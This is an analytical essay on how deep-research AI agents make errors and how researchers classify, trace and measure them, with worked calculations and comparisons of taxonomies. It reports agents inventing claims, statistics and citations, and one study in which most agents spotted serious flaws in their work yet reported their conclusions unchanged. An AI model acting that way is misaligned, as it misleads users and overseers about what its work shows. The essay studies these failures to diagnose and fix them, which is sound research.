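To separate fabrication from misattribution, Zhan and colleagues' program checks claims in two rounds. In the first round, it checks each claim in the final report against the documents that the claim cites, and each claim in the intermediate summaries against everything the system had retrieved. In the second round, it checks the cited claims that failed against all the retrieved documents. If it finds support, the claim is a misattribution. Otherwise, the claim is a fabrication. The program also rechecks intermediate claims that failed, because they may be valid inferences from earlier findings.

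"Fabrication" here means only that nothing the system retrieved supports the claim. A true statement from the model's memory would count as fabrication, even if published papers support it.

The check also wouldn't fully settle the case of the PILLAR trial and the 75% preference for an injection. If the system took the figure from another trial, the error would be Mis-sourced Evidence under DeepFact's scheme, but the program would label it a fabrication because that trial wouldn't support a claim about PILLAR. A person reading the trajectory could still find the 75% and see where it came from.

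### Rates for six systems

Zhan and colleagues tested six systems on 100 difficult queries, half of them open-ended. They altered 25 of the queries so that no correct answer existed. The table gives the results from the February 2026 version.

| System | Fabricated or misattributed claims | Neglect score (0 to 1) | Faulty planned actions | Conditions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 21.7% | 0.28 | 1.7% | 18.7% |
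| OpenAI | 22.1% | 0.31 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Perplexity | 22.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen | 23.1% | 0.24 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Grok | 27.4% | 0.48 | not available | not available |
| Salesforce (open-source) | 32.3% | 0.10 | 2.9% | 28.8% |

A higher neglect score means that a system did worse at prioritising the material it had retrieved. Grok has no planning results because its web page didn't show the intermediate steps.

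These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, especially for Gemini. In that version, Zhan and colleagues chose the other 75 queries because Gemini's system had done badly on them. A later revision used two open-source systems to choose the queries instead. All six systems are older than those of late 2026.

Separating the two kinds of bad claim changes how the systems compare. Salesforce's system had the highest combined rate, but misattributions made up more than 20 of its 32 percentage points, leaving at most 12 for fabrications. OpenAI's system had a lower combined rate but a higher fabrication rate, about 15%. An editor could often correct the Salesforce system's bad claims by finding the right source among the documents it had retrieved, but no retrieved document would support most of the bad claims from OpenAI's system.

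The program labelled 95% of claims correctly in one standard fact-checking dataset and 87% in another, but real trajectories have no comparable answer key. Two annotators therefore checked its work on 20 trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues rewrote its instructions after each round. The share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to 46% and then to 4%. The researchers appear to have used the same 20 trajectories in every round, so the error rate on new ones may be higher.

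### Evidence that a system retrieved but didn't use

To calculate the neglect score, the program sorts the retrieved passages into groups on the same topic and ranks the groups by relevance to the query. It treats a group as used if at least one of its passages supported a claim. For an ignored group with S passages and rank R, where L is the number of lower-ranked groups that the system did use,

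penalty = S × L / R.

The program adds up the penalties and divides by an estimate of the worst possible total, in which the system ignores the same number of groups but picks the most relevant ones:

worst total ≈ number of groups used × Σ S/R over the top-ranked groups.

Suppose a system researching later school starts retrieves five groups of passages:

| Rank | Topic | Passages | Used? | Penalty |
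|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the extra sleep lasts | 2 | No | 2 × 3 / 1 = 6 |
| 2 | Sleep in the first weeks | 6 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | School marks | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Road accidents | 2 | No | 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5 |
| 5 | Bus timetables | 1 | Yes | 0 |

The total is 6.5. The worst possible total is 3 × (2/1 + 6/2) = 15, which the system would get by ignoring the top two groups and using the other three. The score is therefore 6.5 / 15 ≈ 0.43. Nearly all of the score comes from ignoring the evidence on whether the extra sleep lasts, which is also the most serious omission.

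However, the score doesn't measure how much a system leaves out. If this system had used only the top group and ignored the other four, it would have scored a perfect 0, because no group it ignored would have ranked above the one it used. Salesforce's low score may partly reflect its narrower searches, as Zhan and colleagues suggest. The score also doesn't depend on which side the ignored evidence supports, so it isn't a rate of cherry-picking.

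Zhan and colleagues found that systems used more of what they retrieved early in a run and neglected the most in the last third, even though the documents retrieved then were more relevant. They think a system may pay less attention to new material once it has many early findings. It is also possible that later searches mostly confirm what a system already has, so it needs less of what they return.

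Changing the model made little difference to this pattern. In a test of only 20 queries, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system, and their measure of early use went from 38.9% to 39.4%. An even spread over three equal parts would give 33%, so the skew towards early use in this system was modest.

They also report that systems are more likely to use repeated information. In Gemini's runs, the groups it used contained 4.0 passages on average, and those it ignored contained 2.5. All six systems ignored small groups more often, even among groups of nearly equal relevance.

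The way the program counts use could produce this result without any preference. One used passage is enough for the whole group to count as used, so larger groups have more chances. If each passage has a chance p of being used, independently of the others, a group of S passages counts as used with probability

1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

With p = 0.2, a system has a 20% chance of using a single passage and a 59% chance of using at least one passage from a group of four. Comparing groups of equal relevance doesn't remove the larger group's advantage. Showing a preference for repetition would require comparing how often systems use individual passages from large and small groups.

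### Errors that lead to other errors

If a system wrongly notes that a sleep study covered primary schools, it may search for more studies of young children and then write a paragraph about them. The paragraph may report those studies accurately, but its topic results from the mistake about the sleep study.

Zhan and colleagues linked one faulty claim or action to another if the later fault depended on the earlier one. They did this for Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, the only systems with detailed enough records. In Gemini's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain of linked errors occurred in the first third of the run. In Salesforce's system, more than 40% of errors occurred in the last third.

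Early errors are not necessarily common, though. Even for Gemini, which Zhan and colleagues describe as susceptible to this problem, only about 1.7% of planned actions built on a fabricated claim. That is a share of all planned actions, while the 57% is a share of the errors that started a chain. The chains also include links from one claim to another, which the 1.7% figure does not count.

The concentration in the first third may also reflect opportunity. An early error has many later steps to affect, while an error in the last step has none. Suppose errors occur evenly through a run, and the chance that an error spreads is proportional to the part of the run that remains. With t for the position in the run, from 0 to 1, the first third would contain

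∫₀^(1/3) (1 − t) dt / ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = 5/9 ≈ 56%

of the errors that spread. This is close to the observed figure, so the result doesn't show that these systems make more mistakes at the start. It still supports checking early claims carefully, because an early mistake can affect more of the report.

For the 50 questions with short answers, a language model also looked for the earliest error that made the final answer wrong. For most systems, this was usually a fabrication in an intermediate summary. In some runs, the system invented an answer even though the program had found no error in the earlier steps. Either the error first arose in the final answer or the program missed an earlier one.

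A record of claims makes these chains easier to follow. Wang and colleagues built an auditing system that records where an agent introduces each claim, where the claim first affects the answer and which later steps rely on it. It then checks the evidence for each claim and traces unsupported ones through the steps that depend on them. The system improved the accuracy of locating faulty steps, including the first one, by up to 30 percentage points. An unsupported guess counts as an error only once the agent treats it as established, so agents aren't penalised for ordinary exploration.

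### Tracing a sentence back to one agent

A developer may care more about which part of the program to change than about which kind of reasoning failed. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced faulty sentences through three open-source systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q.

Their method tests an agent only against the material it received. It assumes that this material is correct, so an agent isn't blamed for repeating someone else's mistake. A sentence can fail in four ways:

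| Error | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence |
| Uncited input reliance | The input supports the sentence, but a necessary part of it has no citation |
| Uncited output | The input has citations, but the agent leaves them all out |
| Insufficient citations | The agent includes some citations but not all the necessary ones |

Tracing starts with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but lacks support from the sources it cites. The program checks whether the agent that wrote the sentence made one of the four errors. If it did, the search ends there. Otherwise, the program finds the passages that the agent relied on and checks the agents that wrote them. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

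In one trace from AI-Q, a search tool summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. The summary included a commitment to share tracking data through joint databases, which none of the pages contained. The researcher agent copied this claim into its notes with links to the pages, and the orchestrator repeated it in the report. A reader who opened the links would find real articles that didn't support the claim, and might conclude that the writer had misread them.

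In another trace, the researcher agent invented a procedure for resizing a computer cluster on a schedule, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague statement about scheduled limits. This statement looked like a loose generalisation, but the trace showed that it came from the invented procedure.

People who repeated the test on 50 AI-Q sentences chose the same label as the program for 76% of them, and agreed with its choice of supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. If each handover in a trace has a 75% chance of leading to the right passage, independently of the others, a trace through two handovers has about a 56% chance (0.75²) of reaching the right passage. The overall pattern of errors is therefore more reliable than the stage blamed for an error in any single sentence.

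### Why the agent with fewer errors got most of the blame

Hirsch and colleagues tested about 200 sentences from most of the agents, using 20 research questions. In AI-Q, the researcher agent made errors in 70.8% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and 14.8% with the researcher.

The tracing method explains part of this difference. It works backwards and stops at the first agent that fails the test, so it assigns responsibility to the last agent that made an error. If the researcher invents a finding and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method assigns responsibility to the orchestrator and does not record the invention.

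A calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the orchestrator's error rate and b the researcher's. If the orchestrator used the notes at random and every faulty note produced a faulty sentence, its share of the blame would be

a / (a + (1 − a)b) = 0.309 / (0.309 + 0.691 × 0.708) ≈ 39%.

The observed share is more than twice as high, so the order of testing can't fully explain it. About 41% of AI-Q's sentences that needed a citation failed. Dividing that 41% by the shares of blame puts the orchestrator's errors in about 35% of all the sentences that needed a citation and the researcher's in about 6%. The 35% is close to the orchestrator's own error rate, but the 6% is far below the 49% (0.691 × 0.708) that random use of the notes would produce. Most of the researcher's faulty sentences therefore either didn't reach the report or didn't make a sentence in it fail.

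An agent's error rate is a poor measure of the damage it does. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator had an error rate of 16.8% but received 52.6% of the blame, and the agent that drafted the chapters received the rest. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator failed on 92.5% of its sentences and received all the blame.

About 69% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were also citation faults, not false claims, and the other 31% were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues count a true sentence without a citation as an error, but DeepFact's checkers would call it supported. Even the hallucinations may include true statements, because they were checked only against the agent's input. The 84.7% figure therefore shows where reports lose their support and can't be used as the orchestrator's share of factual errors.

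In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. The system used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent, while AI-Q and MS-Agent had stronger models as orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more than the arrangement of agents, but they didn't run the same system with different models to test this.

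### Whether knowing the source of an error helps to repair it

Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator passages that the search tool had copied from single pages, in place of the researcher's unreliable notes. These passages had an error rate of only 3.8%. The other repair instructed the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

The table gives the results on 50 questions, with standard errors. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentences they accompany.

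| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Copied passages instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both repairs raised citation recall by about five percentage points without a clear loss of quality, but the gains are uncertain. If the three sets of results were independent, the standard error of each gain would be between 5 and 6 points, about as large as the gain itself. It may be smaller because each version answered the same questions, but Hirsch and colleagues don't report it.

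The instruction also changed the kinds of errors the orchestrator made. Missing citations fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but all citation faults together fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of other citation faults rose from 22% to 47%. Their number probably rose too, because otherwise the orchestrator's total errors would have had to fall by more than half, which is unlikely when recall rose by only five points. Some sentences that had lacked citations probably now had incomplete ones, or relied on notes that had no citations.

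These results partly support the premise that locating an error shows how to repair it. The diagnosis led to two easy changes, and both seem to have helped, but it didn't identify one specific part to repair. Replacing the researcher's notes worked about as well as instructing the orchestrator, even though the errors had been attributed mainly to the orchestrator.

DeepFact's stages would have been a weaker guide to the repairs. DeepFact classifies a wrong attribution as a collection error, which suggests improving the search, but both repairs left the search unchanged. The label Omitted Counter-Evidence is similarly unclear in the example of the ignored meta-analysis, because the error could require either a better plan or another database.

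The error types are more useful for correcting a report than for preventing similar errors in the next one. If a sentence omits "on school nights", an editor can restore the phrase without knowing which agent removed it. A developer who wants to prevent such omissions needs the trajectory to find out whether the phrase was lost in the summary, the notes or the final draft.

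## How error taxonomies are built

An editor correcting a report and a developer repairing a system need different things from a list of error types. Whether a list suits the editor or the developer depends on what its builders classified, how they grouped it and how finely they divided the groups.

The table compares DeepFact's scheme with four others. The OPPO team published DEFT, the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy, in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* in December 2025. The other three date from 2026.

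| Scheme | Unit | Organising principle | Types | Source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact | Sentence in a finished report | Stage of research, with one violated principle per type | 22 in 3 stages | A pilot check of real reports, of unstated size |
| DEFT | Record of one run, including the report | Phase of the system's work | 14 in 3 groups | About 1,000 reports |
| Yu and colleagues | Single step or whole run | Whether the use of tools or the reasoning failed | 18 at 2 levels | A sample of trajectories |
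| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Whole trajectory, with code and data | Stage and root cause | 45 | Trajectories from 100 research tasks |
| *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* | Answer to a question about scientific papers | Visible fault in the answer | 20 in 7 categories | 68 questions and answers, then ten more experts |

### Choices that shape the types

Faults labelled by sentence are the easiest to correct, because the editor knows where to look. But some faults are inconsistencies between parts of a report. The OPPO team describe a product report that claimed to cover more than 25 tablet models, while its tables listed only 14. A labeller who looks at whole runs can catch such faults, but the label doesn't tell an editor which sentence to change.

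Error types based on causes are harder to assign than types based on visible faults. Anyone with a report and its source can see that a number has changed, but finding out why requires the trajectory and often some guesswork. All five schemes started from observed failures, whereas the short lists from Zhan, Hirsch and their colleagues follow from simple distinctions, such as cited or uncited. These lists leave fewer gaps, but their types are broad.

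Builders also have to decide whether one fault, or one report, can have several labels. Yu and colleagues allow several. In 100 runs of Open Deep Research, they found weakly grounded or invented content in 25 reports, only 5 of which had no other fault. If each run could have only one label, the count for this fault could be anything from 5 to 25, depending on which fault took priority.

Narrower error types describe each error more precisely but contain fewer examples. Of the 501 sentences in DeepFact's test set that nobody deliberately falsified, 27.0%, or about 135, lacked support. If these errors were spread evenly over 22 types, each type would have about six, and the 95% confidence interval for its share of all errors would run from roughly 2% to 9%. Counts by type, which Huang and colleagues did not publish, could therefore hardly have shown which types were common. An even spread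 over the three stages would give about 45 errors per stage, enough to reveal a large difference between stages.

### How DeepFact got its 22 types

Huang and colleagues began with a pilot study in which they gave research questions to several deep research systems and tried to check the resulting claims against the published literature. They sorted the recurring faults they noticed into collection, analysis and generalisation, and gave each type a code, a definition, an example and the name of the principle it violates, such as "provenance" or "numerical fidelity".

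The paper devotes only a few sentences to this derivation. It omits how many reports or errors the researchers read in the pilot, who sorted them, which candidate types they merged or dropped, and why they stopped at 22 types. It cites Kuhlthau, and Pirolli and Card, for the stages but doesn't explain how either work leads to these three.

The pilot may have leaned towards AI research. About half of the examples of error types come from that field, and its annotators included specialists in training language models and in document retrieval. Other subjects may produce errors that the list doesn't cover. For example, a report on eighteenth-century politics might quote a real satirical pamphlet accurately but treat it as sincere, and no type clearly fits that error.

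Naming the principle that each error type violates gives writers a rule to follow and checkers a more definite question than whether a sentence seems wrong. However, having a separate principle for each of the 22 types doesn't group them any further, and one mistake can violate two principles. For example, a report that leaves out a contrary meta-analysis violates both "completeness" and "balanced synthesis".

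This derivation was good enough for planting errors in sentences, which requires only a varied list of realistic mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that the list is complete.

### How DEFT got its 14 categories

The OPPO team documented their method in much more detail. They adapted grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from their data instead of starting with a theory. Researchers compare each new observation with the existing categories and stop when new data no longer add categories.

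1. A language model wrote a failure report on each run, listing what had gone wrong and suggesting causes.
2. Five models from different companies acted as coders: Qwen3-Max-Preview, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. They read the run and the failure report and named each fault, reusing an existing concept if one matched and adding a new one if not. They started with three seed concepts based on two earlier taxonomies.
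3. Another model turned each concept into a list of numbers. If two lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, meaning an angle of no more than 53 degrees between them, a language model decided whether to merge the two concepts. The team also deleted concepts that appeared too rarely.
4. Three human experts labelled 24 runs with the draft categories, then 54 runs in each of two further rounds. After each round they spent about five hours settling disagreements and refining the definitions.
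5. The team sorted the final categories into reasoning, retrieval and generation.

They divided the systems into two groups for the first three steps. These are the numbers of concepts that remained, added up over the five coders in the first two rows:

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First list of concepts | 375 | 1,193 |
| Merging within each coder's list | 73 | 76 |
| Merging across coders | 39 | 29 |
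| Merging the two groups | 51 in total | |
| Expert rounds | 14 in total | |

The coders' first lists differed greatly in length. For group B, DeepSeek produced 477 concepts and Grok 29, but after the first merging DeepSeek had 12 and Grok 16. The length of the first list therefore depended more on how readily a model created new names than on how many kinds of failure it identified.

The seed concepts may have influenced the result. One of them, Failure to Understand Requirements, became a final category almost word for word. The other two, which concern skipping the search for information and ignoring the requested format, closely resemble two other final categories. These three categories make up 21% of the list but account for 37.6% of the failures that the team later counted. The earlier taxonomies may have already included the most common failures, or the coders may have looked for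 failures that matched the seeds. Repeating the coding without seeds would help settle this.

The merging step also has weaknesses. In the published pseudocode, merging stops as soon as the model does not combine the most similar pair, even if other similar pairs remain. The experts could combine those duplicates later. Deleting rare concepts is harder to undo, and it matters because a rare fault can still do serious harm. The team don't give the threshold they used for deletion.

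As a final check, they examined 36 runs by two systems that they had kept out of the construction, WebThinker and OpenManus, and found no new category. (Their description of the sample, six runs in each language, seems to add up to 24 for two systems.) They concluded that the list had reached saturation, the point at which more data add no categories. But if a missing kind of failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that 36 random runs contain no example is

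(1 − p)³⁶.

This chance falls below 5% only when p is above about 8%, so the check could easily have missed a kind of failure that affects one run in twenty. Broad categories also make saturation easier to reach, because a labeller can fit almost any weak argument under Deficient Analytical Rigor.

### What DEFT's frequencies measure

The most frequent category is Strategic Content Fabrication, which is the source of the "nearly 20%" figure for invented content in The Decoder's article. The last column compares each definition with the definition of factual error used for DeepFact.

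| Category | Group | Share of failures | Factual error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Content Fabrication | Generation | 18.95% | Yes |
| Insufficient External Information Acquisition | Retrieval | 16.30% | Possibly |
| Lack of Analytical Depth | Reasoning | 11.09% | No |
| Content Specification Deviation (wrong style or format) | Generation | 10.73% | No |
| Failure to Understand Requirements | Reasoning | 10.55% | No |
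| Verification Mechanism Failure | Retrieval | 8.72% | Possibly |
| Rigid Planning Strategy | Reasoning | 5.60% | No |
| Deficient Analytical Rigor | Generation | 4.31% | Possibly |
| Information Integration Failure | Retrieval | 2.91% | Possibly |
| Information Representation Misalignment (poor sources presented like good ones) | Retrieval | 2.91% | Possibly |
| Redundant Content Piling | Generation | 2.51% | No |
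| Information Handling Deficiency | Retrieval | 2.26% | Possibly |
| Structural Organization Dysfunction | Generation | 2.26% | No |
| Limited Analytical Scope | Reasoning | 0.90% | No |

About 44% of the failures are not factual errors. A report can be shallow, repetitive and in the wrong format while every sentence in it is true. Another 37% are in categories that may or may not involve a false sentence. For example, a system may fail to verify a source that happens to be right.

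DEFT's groups also don't correspond to DeepFact's stages. An invented study counts as a generation failure in DEFT but as a collection error in DeepFact. The error in the report that applied a figure for high-speed trains to metro trains is a retrieval failure in DEFT, under Information Handling Deficiency, even though the system had already found a better source. It would be an analysis error in DeepFact. DEFT's figures of 28% for reasoning, 33% for retrieval and 39% for generation therefore can't be used as estimates for DeepFact's three stages.

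These are shares of failures, so they don't show how many reports contain one. The scores that the OPPO team gave each system provide some idea. With E for the number of errors in a group and D for the number of tasks,

score = D × cos(E/D × π/2).

With 100 tasks, Kimi K2's scores of 93.5 for reasoning, 82.7 for retrieval and 20.3 for generation correspond to 23, 38 and 87 errors. The cosine in the scoring formula shrinks differences between good systems and stretches those between bad ones. The first 29 errors lower a system's score by 10 points, while going from 71 errors to 100 lowers it by 44. The plain counts would be easier to interpret.

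### Three other ways to divide failures

Yu and colleagues separated system-level errors from task-level errors. The ten system-level types cover failures such as a malformed command, a search tool used to open a web page, or a site that blocks automated visitors. A program extracts each command from the agent's trajectory, and a language model compares it with the agent's stated intention. The eight task-level types cover failures of search and reasoning, and people derived them by reading a sample of trajectories.

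This separation prevents a blocked page from counting as bad reasoning. But only three task-level types apply to research reports. One, Goal Drifting, means straying from the user's request, which is not a factual error. The others are Synthesis Hallucination and a single type covering both ignored contradictions and reliance on one source. A misread percentage and an invented study would both fit best under Synthesis Hallucination, although an editor would handle them differently.

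*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) sorts failures much more finely, into 45 patterns. Experts read complete trajectories of agents that had planned a study, run it and written it up. They recorded the failures they saw and regrouped them until further reading added nothing new. Each pattern belongs to one of six stages, from planning to self-review, or to a seventh group for failures that span several stages. It also has one of four root causes, such as claims that are no longer based on the evidence.

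An AI judge then found 12,712 instances in 800 trajectories, or about 16 per trajectory. In 82.5% of trajectories, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but still reported the conclusion unchanged. DeepFact's scheme can't distinguish this from an ordinary overclaim, because the evidence that the agent had identified the flaw may appear only in the trajectory. Fine-grained error types also reveal differences between systems. For example, invented evidence from the retrieval stage appeared in 13 of 100 trajectories for GLM-5.2 and 61 of 100 for GPT-5 mini.

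The researchers describe stage and root cause as independent axes, but each pattern has a fixed stage and cause, so a labeller who chooses a pattern also chooses both. If labellers chose them separately, they could record that two identical faults had different causes. The researchers also kept two rare patterns, one that appeared once and one that appeared three times, whereas the OPPO team deleted rare concepts. Keeping rare patterns makes the list longer but retains categories for faults that may become more common.

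For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, two scientists asked an AI system 68 questions about papers they had written. They and a language-model developer then labelled the faults in the answers, producing 49 labels. The scientists and the developer shared 20 of these, while 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. In one case, a scientist noticed that an answer had left out the main test of a microphone array and described a later one instead, while the developer noted only that crucial information was missing.

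The whole team then reduced the labels to 20 types in seven categories, among them incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine papers. Ten more scientists tested the schema on their own papers and added three kinds of hallucination. The system ran on Mixtral-8x7B, an old and fairly small model, so the error frequencies are of little use today. The types are still more useful because they describe errors that a knowledgeable reader can see in an answer.

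### One sentence under five schemes

The sentence about language learners from the DeepFact material shows how these choices affect a label. It applies a study's correlation for achievement emotions as a whole (r = 0.798) to positive emotions alone, and adds a claim about negative emotions that has no basis in the study. The report also describes the finding correctly in the passage Huang and colleagues print as context.

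The labels in the table follow from the published definitions, though another reader might choose differently.

| Scheme | Likely label | What the label reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact | Semantic/Entity Swap | The report replaced one measure with another | The correct version elsewhere in the report |
| DEFT | Information Integration Failure | The report is inconsistent | Which version is wrong |
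| Yu and colleagues | Synthesis Hallucination | The evidence doesn't support the sentence | Whether the system misread the study or invented the finding |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Citation that doesn't support its sentence | The claim has lost touch with its source | The number itself is right |
| *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* | Misinterpretation and self-contradiction | The system misunderstood the paper and contradicted itself | Where in the process this happened |

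DeepFact's label is the most useful for correcting the first half of the sentence, because it points the editor to the words "positive emotions". It doesn't cover the second half, about negative emotions. A labeller using DEFT might put that half under Strategic Content Fabrication, and the sentence would then count as a generation error instead of a retrieval error.

The correct passage is valuable to a developer because it shows that the system had access to the right finding and lost it later, so a better search wouldn't have helped. Of the five labels, only DEFT's and the expert schema's keep any of this information.

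### Recording how serious an error is

Counting errors by type gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a disastrous one. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* removed its label for misleading answers because many kinds of error can mislead, and being misleading is a consequence of an error. That is a good reason not to make it a type, but readers care about consequences, so a scheme needs to record them separately.

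DeepFact's five-point scale for the importance of a claim is a start, but the size of the error matters too. Suppose a report on school starts makes three mistakes:

- It gives the main finding as 19 minutes of extra sleep instead of 18.
- It puts the number of schools in Norway ten times too high in a background remark.
- It gives the main finding as 18 per cent instead of 18 minutes.

The first mistake affects an important claim but hardly changes it. The second is large but affects nothing else in the report. Only the third would mislead someone deciding whether to change a school's timetable. A simple way to record severity is therefore to ask whether correcting the error would change the answer to the user's question. A finer scale is also possible, such as the financial benchmark's scoring of errors from 0 to 5.

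Severity matters even more when the unit is a step in an agent's trajectory, because agents can recover from failed steps. Yu and colleagues found system-level errors in 72% of the steps that one agent, MiroThinker-30B, took on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, 25% of its steps had such errors, but it answered 17% of the questions correctly. A count of faulty steps is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the answer, though the comparison doesn't show that errors are harmless, because the two tests differ in difficulty.

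### When models do the coding

The main advantage of using models as coders is scale. DeepFact needed more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, so reading about 1,000 full reports and their trajectories by hand would take a great deal of expert time. Models from different companies may also pick out different things, which is why the OPPO team used five.

The five coders were less independent than this suggests, because they all received the same failure report on each run. In one report that the team print as an example, Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed an agent's report on Obsidian, a note-taking program. Gemini called two dates in July 2025 "entirely false future events" and wrote that Obsidian had no core plugin called Bases.

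But some of the coding models came out in August 2025 or later, so July was already in the past. Obsidian also introduced a core plugin called Bases that year. Gemini apparently treated events after its training as inventions. The dates may still have been wrong, but they were not in the future. A false alarm like this could reach all five coders and then look like agreement among them. Frequent false alarms would inflate the share of failures attributed to fabrication. Coders with web access could have looked up the plugin.

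The name Strategic Content Fabrication assumes a motive that coders cannot observe. Its definition covers invented methods, data or cases that imitate scholarly rigour "to create a false impression of credibility". A coder can see that a report contains an invented return on an investment fund, but not whether the system was trying to impress the reader or just filling a gap. A neutral name, such as "invented content", would describe the same observations without that assumption.

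Human experts reviewed DEFT's categories, but they started from concepts the models had produced and labelled at most 132 runs over the three rounds. A kind of failure missing from those concepts could be added only if an expert noticed it in the runs they labelled.

Human coders also miss errors. When the ten scientists read answers about their own papers without guidance, only one noticed invented citation details. Eight found such errors when they worked through a list of questions based on the expert schema. But the list can have the same drawback as DEFT's seed concepts, since people may look mainly for the errors it covers. This is a reason to let coders read some material freely before they see any categories.

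Alternatively, people can define the types and use models only to count them. Yu and colleagues did this with GPT-5 as the judge, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* used an agent that could open every file and run the code. The agent had to support each fault with something a person could look up, such as a line in a log, a file name or an exact number. The same requirement would have exposed the mistake about Obsidian, because Gemini would have had to produce evidence that the plugin didn't exist.

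## How error taxonomies are tested

A carefully built list of error types can still be hard to apply, or leave out common errors. Testing one involves four separate questions.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the errors real? | Someone with access to the sources confirms each recorded error |
| Do people assign the same type? | Several people label the same errors without consulting each other |
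| Do the types cover new errors? | People label errors that played no part in creating the list, and record any that fit no type |
| Does the scheme help? | Editors or developers find or fix more errors with it than without it |

Agreement between people checking a scheme can depend on the question they are asked. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested AI agents that try to reproduce published results in social science, and traced each divergence to a source of error. Two people then checked some of the same divergences. They agreed every time that the divergence was meaningful, but only 48% of the time on whether the named source was right, largely because one of them answered "unsure" more often.

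### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people sort the same errors by stage and choose the same stage for 80% of them. Some of that agreement would occur even if they guessed. If each of them puts 50% of the errors under analysis, 30% under generalisation and 20% under collection, random labels in those proportions would agree on

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

of the errors. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining agreement the two people achieved:

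κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.68.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance = 1 − 0.20 / 0.62 ≈ 0.68.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, while alpha and Fleiss' kappa work for any number. Raw agreement percentages, such as the 76% match between people and a program in tracing AI-Q's sentences, are hard to compare across studies because the level of agreement expected by chance varies.

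The correction matters most for rare types. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents, had two people label 300 records and reported their agreement for each of 32 subcategories. These are two of them:

| Subcategory | Both chose it | Only one chose it | Neither chose it | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and law enforcement interventions | 50 | 8 | 242 | 97.3% | 0.91 |
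| Conflict of interest protections | 1 | 9 | 290 | 97.0% | 0.17 |

Raw agreement is nearly the same in both rows, but in the lower row it comes almost entirely from records that obviously don't belong in the subcategory. Of the ten records that at least one annotator put there, the annotators agreed on one. Many of DeepFact's 22 types would be about this rare in a sample of ordinary size.

Kappa can also be low when annotators agree on almost every case. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, one annotator accepted the program's label for the type of divergence in all 27 cases, and the other accepted 26 and was unsure about one. They agreed on 96% of cases, yet kappa was 0, because two people who accept almost every label would agree that often by chance. Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.96. A study should therefore publish the counts as well as the coefficient.

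Measuring annotator agreement separately for each error type, rather than only as an average for the whole scheme, shows which definitions need work. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, three people labelled 536 cases. Kappa for one of the four categories was only 0.374, because the annotators disagreed about what counted as repeated or stalled progress. The researchers then wrote an explicit rule for that category.

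Agreement usually improves as annotators discuss their differences. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), kappa started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and later reached 0.65 and 0.72 for the type of failure, depending on where the failures came from. Three experts applied the 45 patterns in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* to 50 trajectories and reached 0.85, but only in the fifth round. They agreed more easily on failures such as code that contradicts the report than on those that required them to judge the agent's own reflection. An editor who has only the written definitions will probably do about as well as experts do in a first round, so papers should report first-round agreement too.

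Two annotators can also agree on a label that is wrong. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines nine types of incorrect citation, which two annotators applied independently to 15 examples. Their kappa was 0.763, which corresponds to agreement on 12 examples. A machine-learning expert then confirmed 10 of those 12 labels (83.3%). On a second set of 49 examples, kappa was lower, at 0.634, but the expert confirmed every agreed label. With only 15 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the first kappa runs from roughly 0.5 to 1, so the difference in kappa between the two sets means little.

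### DEFT's reliability figures

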